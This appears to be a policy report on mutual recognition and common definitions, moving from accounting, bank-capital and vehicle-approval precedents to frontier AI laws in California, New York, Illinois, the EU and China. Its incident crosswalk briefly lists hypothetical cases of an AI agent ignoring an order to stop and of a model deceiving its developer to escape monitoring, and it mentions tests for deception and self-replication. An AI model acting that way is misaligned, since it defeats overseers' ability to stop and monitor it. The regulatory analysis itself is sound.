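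In 2002 the American accounting standard-setter and the International Accounting Standards Board agreed to bring their standards together. On 15 November 2007, with that work unfinished, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) voted to stop requiring foreign companies that used the international standards to reconcile their accounts with American ones. The exemption covered only the text issued by the international board, not changes made by governments. The EU had removed some provisions on hedging from its version, and a company that relied on that change would still have to reconcile after a transition period.

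The EU accepted American accounting standards as equivalent to international ones from 2009, but convergence then slowed. The international and American accounting boards issued nearly identical standards on revenue in 2014 but chose different rules for loan losses. For a healthy loan, the international standard counts losses from defaults expected in the next 12 months, while the American one counts those expected over the loan's whole life. Suppose a bank makes €100 million of five-year loans with all principal due at the end, 1% of the remaining borrowers default each year, and the bank loses 40% of the amount each time. Before discounting, it would initially record an expected loss of €0.4 million under the international standard and about €2 million under the American one.

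12 months: 1% × 40% × €100 million = €0.4 million

Whole life: (1 − 0.99^5) × 40% × €100 million ≈ €2 million

The SEC never required American companies to switch to the international standards, and a 2012 staff report made no recommendation on whether they should. Yet the SEC has continued to accept foreign companies' international accounts, even though the convergence that was supposed to justify this has ended.

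The SEC kept its own means of checking, which probably helps explain this. Its staff review foreign companies' filings and can demand explanations or bring a case. American law also requires inspections of foreign audit firms whose clients list in the United States. China refused full access to its auditors' working papers for more than a decade. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in shares of companies whose auditors American inspectors couldn't check, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in.

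### The conditions that recur

The same five conditions come up in these cases, though no arrangement meets all of them fully.

| Condition | Basel | 1958 vehicle agreement | Clearing houses | International accounts in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed quantity | A minimum, with national departures | Yes for the strictest WLTP version, no for regional ones | Similar outcomes | No, two sets of standards |
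| Access to raw data | Bank data on deviations | The approval file, on request | Through agreements between supervisors | Company filings and auditors' papers |
| Power to re-test | Not part of peer review | Only after the product is on sale | Limited at first, wider in the EU since 2020 | SEC reviews the accounts itself |
| Way to withdraw recognition | None, only a lower grade | National sales bans; the approving country cancels | Either side can revoke its decision | The SEC can change its rule |
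| Comparable enforcement | Not assessed | Assumed | Part of the comparison | The SEC enforces against all listed companies |

In accounting, recognition has not required an agreed quantity, probably because the SEC uses accounts mainly to inform investors, who can allow for a difference if they know about it. A company doesn't pass or fail because its profit is €1 million higher. Where a rule sets a pass mark, as a capital requirement or an emission limit does, a different definition can change the legal result. That would explain why countries using the WLTP refused to recognise each other's regional versions, even though they had written the test together.

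Access to data matters most when the authority that did the original check has a reason to be lenient. The 1958 agreement gives other countries the approval file, but the file can't show how the cars on sale behave. Basel's peer reviews have a similar limitation, and separate exercises with identical portfolios were needed to show how far banks' models disagreed. The EU seems to have drawn this lesson for clearing houses. Since January 2020, ESMA has been able to directly supervise and inspect the most important foreign ones. This makes recognition safer but leaves less of the mutual trust that was supposed to save everyone work.

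Withdrawing recognition is harder than it looks. After Brexit, the EU recognised British clearing houses only until a fixed date, partly to encourage banks to move their clearing to the EU. So much of it stayed in London that the EU has extended the date repeatedly, most recently to June 2028. The American threat to ban trading in Chinese companies' shares over audits was more credible because those companies had more to lose from a ban than American exchanges did.

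Governments can also withdraw recognition for reasons unrelated to the quality of the rules. In June 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over a wider political treaty, although it had not found that Swiss supervision had worsened. Switzerland retaliated by barring EU exchanges from trading Swiss shares. A company that relies on recognition therefore takes on a political risk, which it could avoid by complying with both sets of rules.

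Comparable enforcement is the condition that written agreements are least able to secure. Volkswagen's software was illegal in both Europe and the United States, but the penalties differed greatly. NHTSA had recognized this problem when it declined to rely on other countries' approvals, and the United States has stayed outside the 1958 agreement ever since.

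## Whether common definitions or mutual recognition can work for frontier AI

Between September 2025 and July 2026, three American states adopted nearly the same definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk, the clearest convergence in AI law so far. Several laws contain clauses that would allow some form of mutual recognition, but no government appears to have used one. How far common definitions or mutual recognition can go depends on the metric, because governments can share a count of training operations much more easily than a judgement about whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

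### How three states came to share a definition

New York's legislature approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53, and the two texts differed substantially. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes the original bill, including the compute-cost test that New York later dropped. The bill also covered some models made by distilling a frontier model.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December but objected in a memorandum that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) explains that a New York governor can agree changes with legislative leaders before signing a bill, and the legislature then passes them separately. Hochul used this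 procedure to bring the Act into line with California's law. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call the result a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", a term modeled on the Brussels effect.

Illinois followed in July. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, in which California provides transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, offers the less flattering explanation that the most demanding proposals failed and the ones that passed mirrored existing industry practice. Both accounts could be true, since a developer that already publishes a safety framework has little reason to oppose a law requiring one.

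Critics object that New York converged by weakening its law. The original Act barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised this rule because it gave the public some recourse. The amendments removed it and cut the maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An early version of the bill had also required outside evaluation, but lawmakers removed that requirement after fierce opposition.

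The scope shrank in some respects, but dropping the cost test brought in large models that are cheap to train. The critics are right about the main loss, because New York gave up a rule that could have stopped a release, and neither of the other states has one.

### What could reopen the gap

Most of the remaining differences concern paperwork and enforcement. Illinois requires audits, and New York's Act has no whistleblower protections. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file ownership details and pay a share of the running costs, while California does not.

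The definitions could diverge, however, because each state reviews its own separately. California's first review is due by January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. None of the three laws requires one state to follow another. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 in 2027 and the others waited for their own reviews, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would be exempt in California but still count as a frontier model in New York.

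New York's regulator could also create a gap between the states' rules without new legislation. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lets the new office recommend updates to definitions but not make them, although KPMG's comparison describes updating them as the office's job. The office therefore can't change the 10^26 figure. It can write rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements, so it might define "loss of control", which all three statutes leave undefined. If it decided that an agent is out of control whenever it continues after an order to stop, the hospital incident described earlier would clearly be reportable in New York and still arguable in Illinois.

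### A federal law as a route to one definition

Congress could settle this by replacing the state definitions with its own. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that the FRONTIER Act developed from, would have made the three states' approach federal law and pre-empted other state rules, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would also have licensed the organisations that audit large developers.

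A federal definition would give the EU a single American counterpart to negotiate with. But the FRONTIER Act has its own counting rule for modifications, so it would first replace wording that three states already share.

The White House has pushed to pre-empt state AI laws without waiting for a federal replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order creating a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatening to withhold federal funding. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but California, New York and Illinois kept their laws or went on to pass them. A successful lawsuit against one of these last three states would remove its definition but leave the other two in place, so litigation is a poor way to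 reach a common rule.

### Recognition clauses already written into law

California's clause on federal rules, reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, covers only incident reporting. New York and Illinois adapted the clause with small wording changes that make a large difference.

| Law | Operative words | What a recognised rule or body could replace |
|---|---|---|
| California | "may adopt regulations designating" federal rules | The state's incident-reporting duties |
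| New York | "may adopt regulations designating" federal rules | The same, with copies to the state |
| Illinois | "shall designate" federal rules | The whole Act, to the extent that the developer meets the federal rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 39 | foreign bodies "may be authorised" | European assessment bodies for high-risk systems |

California, New York and Illinois all require the federal reporting rule to be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" their own. If Congress required developers to report incidents within ten days, the rule could meet that standard in California, which allows 15 days, but probably not in New York and Illinois, which allow 72 hours.

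The clauses cover federal "guidance documents" as well as laws. Once a developer declares that it will follow a designated document, failing to do so violates state law, so a state could make a voluntary federal standard binding on any developer that opts in.

None of the state clauses appears to have been used, and there is little they could apply to. No federal law requires frontier developers to report safety incidents, and the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly told its agency that it "shall" designate at least one federal document, but none yet seems to meet the conditions, which include independent audits.

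A different Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, introduced in February 2026, went much further. It would have treated a developer with a suitable safety protocol as meeting its main requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by the EU's safety rules under the Code of Practice process, or signed a testing agreement with a federal agency. It would also have accepted compliance with another state's similar framework. Its recognition of the EU rules was generous, because the developer had only to agree to them and Illinois had no role in checking whether it complied. The law that Illinois enacted in July has no such clause.

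Article 39 of the EU's AI Act looks more like the recognition found in vehicle or machinery law. It lets an assessment body in a country that has an agreement with the EU do the work of a European one, if it meets equivalent requirements. No such agreement appears to cover the AI Act yet. Even if one did, Article 39 would not apply to a frontier model, because these bodies assess high-risk systems, such as some medical and hiring tools, and providers of general-purpose models deal directly with the Commission.

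### Training compute: one record, several totals

A shared rule for counting training compute is the most achievable of the four. The European Commission has already drafted a detailed one in its guidelines, and the American statutes are vague enough that officials could interpret them to include much of it. The main obstacle is that the rule would have to specify whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts, and some developers would benefit from keeping that unclear. Developers also regard how they divide compute between stages of training as a trade secret.

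A better first step would be the stage-by-stage record suggested earlier, which developers would file in confidence. Here is such a record for an invented model, in units of 10^25 operations:

| Stage | Operations | EU | California, narrow reading | California, wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Private synthetic data, used | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
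| Private synthetic data, rejected | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
| Model that scores answers | 0.5 | – | – | 0.5 |
| Total | 11 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 11 |

The developer could still argue that its model is exempt in California. But an official would see that the argument depends on 3 × 10^25 operations of synthetic data and could ask about them. A developer would also find it harder to describe the same work differently to two regulators, since both would have the same record.

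Standards bodies would be the natural choice to write common definitions. CEN and CENELEC write the European standards that support the AI Act, and a company that follows one the Commission has formally accepted is presumed to comply. But they missed their original deadline of April 2025 and have concentrated on high-risk systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers a company's procedures and not how to count operations, and ISO standards usually take years to develop.

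A quicker route would be for the Commission to publish a template and for New York's office to adopt it by rule. California's Department of Technology could recommend the template in its first review. The record would still be only as accurate as the developer's logs, and the template wouldn't close the gap between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, which is a political choice.

### Incidents: one form, several decisions

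CSIS found that governments largely agree on how to regulate a frontier developer, through safety frameworks, risk assessments, safeguards and publication, but disagree on what to regulate. For example, the EU usually covers more incidents, but each side covers some that the other doesn't.

| What happened | EU "serious incident" | State "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|
| A malfunction leads to one death | Yes | Only if it was a loss of control |
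| An agent ignores an order to stop and somebody dies | Yes | Very probably |
| A malfunction does $40 million of damage and hurts nobody | Probably | No |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test, and no harm follows | No | Yes, if catastrophic risk materially increased |

A developer can use this kind of table, called a crosswalk, to see which authorities to notify. The crosswalk can't merge the categories, and officials would have to revise it whenever a law or its interpretation changed.

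A common form would help more. The three states already all ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Asking for the reasons is a weakness because the developer has to decide that an incident qualifies before it reports anything. A better form would start with facts: how many people died or were injured, what the damage cost, whether the agent exceeded its permissions or ignored an order, and whether anyone gained access to the weights. Each authority would then apply its own definition. This would work only if at least one law required the developer to file the form, as the EU's low threshold often would.

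Officials would also need permission to share the forms. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which could plausibly include California or even the EU. The California and Illinois laws list only the state's own legislature, governor and agencies, and the federal government, as recipients. Until those laws change, it would be simpler for the developer to send the same form to every regulator.

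In 2025, the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, and it could maintain a common reporting form. The EU's AI Office and the state agencies would have to make the form compulsory. This seems feasible within a couple of years, since no legislature would have to give up its definition of harm.

### Capability thresholds: accepting somebody else's test

Common definitions and mutual recognition are much harder to achieve for capability thresholds. Developers write their own thresholds, so governments have no legal ones to compare, and test results vary with the testers' effort and access.

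One government could still accept another's evidence without accepting its conclusion. In the earlier toxin example, the new model helped novices much more than the tools of 2021 did, but only a little more than today's public models do. If an American evaluation reported both comparisons, a European official could decide which one mattered. If it reported only that the model was below the threshold, the official would have to trust the American choice of baseline.

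CAISI is the strongest candidate to produce such evaluations. According to CSIS, by summer 2026 it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can't block a model. An executive order in June 2026 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) criticises its secrecy, which is an obstacle to mutual recognition because foreign regulators can't rely on results they don't see.

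The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which gives it a legal way to use outside work while still making the decision itself. Few other governments can do much with a foreign evaluation. Schwab and colleagues found that outside the EU, none of the 20 jurisdictions they studied imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, and that almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on its findings.

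Formal mutual recognition of capability tests is therefore unlikely soon, though close allies may well share results and sometimes test together. Recognition would become more likely if Congress let CAISI license verifiers, because the EU could then assess the licensing rules instead of each report.

### Failure rates: publishing the counts

Since no frontier law sets a maximum failure rate, governments could agree on how to report failure rates before anyone has a legal result to protect. The best proposal, which also requires the least work, is for testers to publish the number of questions asked and how many were answered correctly, answered wrongly, declined or impossible to mark. They would also report the number of attempts per question, whether safeguards were on, who wrote the questions and who marked the answers. Readers could then use the counts to calculate a rate with any of the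 denominators discussed earlier.

Developers might resist because they could no longer choose the rate that makes their models look best. A more legitimate concern is that developers could train on the test questions if testers published them, so the questions would have to stay confidential even when the counts are public.

Illinois has taken a small step in this direction by requiring large developers to provide summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This makes the summaries easier to compare by computer, but the law doesn't specify which numbers they must contain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes a proposed federal framework, saying that its comparable reports and audits rest on "unstated prerequisites". These surely include an agreed way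 to record a test.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the body best placed to write the list. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that this is the new name of the network of AI safety institutes whose joint tests produced such different scores. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network completed its first guidance document on best practice in July 2026.

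The network has run the experiments that show which test conditions matter, and no standards committee can match that work. But the network can't compel anyone to follow its guidance, so someone else would have to write its list of test conditions into a regulation, a purchasing contract or an ISO standard.

### The White House accord's minimum standards

The United States may get something called minimum standards much sooner. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a voluntary AI safety accord. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord includes independent audits and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

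*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on in December. Each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December. It should have "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027.

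Because the commitment says "internal", six companies can meet it with six different standards, and nothing published so far requires them to use the same metrics. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. Basu (2026) sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord currently creates no common definition, so a foreign regulator would have nothing to recognise. It could still become useful if the companies publish their standards, since the planned board could then compare them and ask for a common minimum. California might also designate a later federal document based on those standards, if that document were strict enough on incident reporting.

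### China

China isn't a member of the testing network, and its rules don't use a compute threshold. Companies there register public-facing generative AI services with the authorities and test them against Chinese standards.

China's 2024 security requirements for generative AI services set numerical limits on failures, which the American and European laws don't. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the requirements, and they later became the basis of a national standard. Under the 2024 version, a provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 at random. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

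This is a partial exception to Levy and Perl's finding that no major framework puts a number on acceptable risk. The denominators are clear, and the 5% limit stops a provider from passing by refusing everything. But the provider writes the questions, so it can make the test easier. Most of the risks on the list concern political and social content, discrimination, privacy and commercial violations, so a European regulator would learn little about biological weapons risk from a pass.

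The overlap is larger in China's work on frontier risks. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published tests of frontier models that covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception and self-replication, among other things. American and European testers look for most of the same dangers.

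A common vocabulary and test format are possible, and ISO is a sensible place to develop them because Chinese, American and European standards bodies already take part in its AI committee. Mutual recognition would be harder, because tests for weapons capabilities are far more sensitive than the audit papers that China long kept from American inspectors. Recognition may matter less for Chinese models, because many of the leading ones have downloadable weights, so other countries can test them without China's approval, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025.

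### Objections

The most common worry about mutual recognition is that if every country accepts every other country's evaluations, developers will go to the most lenient institute, as some carmakers allegedly did with approval authorities.

Random re-testing would make that risky. Suppose a lenient institute has passed ten models that should have failed. Another country re-tests a quarter of all approved models, chosen at random, and detects a bad one 80% of the time. Each bad model then has a 20% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one is

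1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

The institute would probably lose its reputation, and perhaps its recognition. But on average, eight of the ten bad models would get through, so re-testing protects the system better than it protects the public from any particular model. Governments should therefore also set conditions for testers in advance. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes that developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on the findings. It also proposes that developers use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

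Jurisdictions that adopt a common definition also share any mistake in it, as the three states do by leaving "loss of control" undefined. The best remedy is to standardise the records that regulators receive and let each jurisdiction keep its own definitions. If every regulator receives the same breakdown of compute or the same facts about an incident, a regulator that chose a bad definition can see what it missed and correct it. Developers would lose some of the simplicity they want from convergence, because the same facts could still lead to different legal results in different jurisdictions.

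Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument from Chatham House, a British think tank, that meaningful global coordination is impossible while private companies hold the data on what models can do. Governments also restrict access to models. According to CSIS, an American export-control directive in June 2026 blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. While such an order is in force, a foreign institute can't re-test the model, whatever agreement its government has signed.

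Commercial secrecy is manageable. Illinois will give auditors access to unredacted documents but let developers ban copying, restrict note-taking and require auditors to read the material on site. Foreign testers could work under similar restrictions. New York and Illinois also make developers keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, so an official could check them later.

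National security limits mutual recognition, because a detailed report on how a model helped design a pathogen or break into a power grid is itself dangerous. Governments will share such reports with a few allies at most. For the gravest risks, recognition will probably stay within small groups of countries that already exchange intelligence, and other countries will have to trust a summary or run their own tests.
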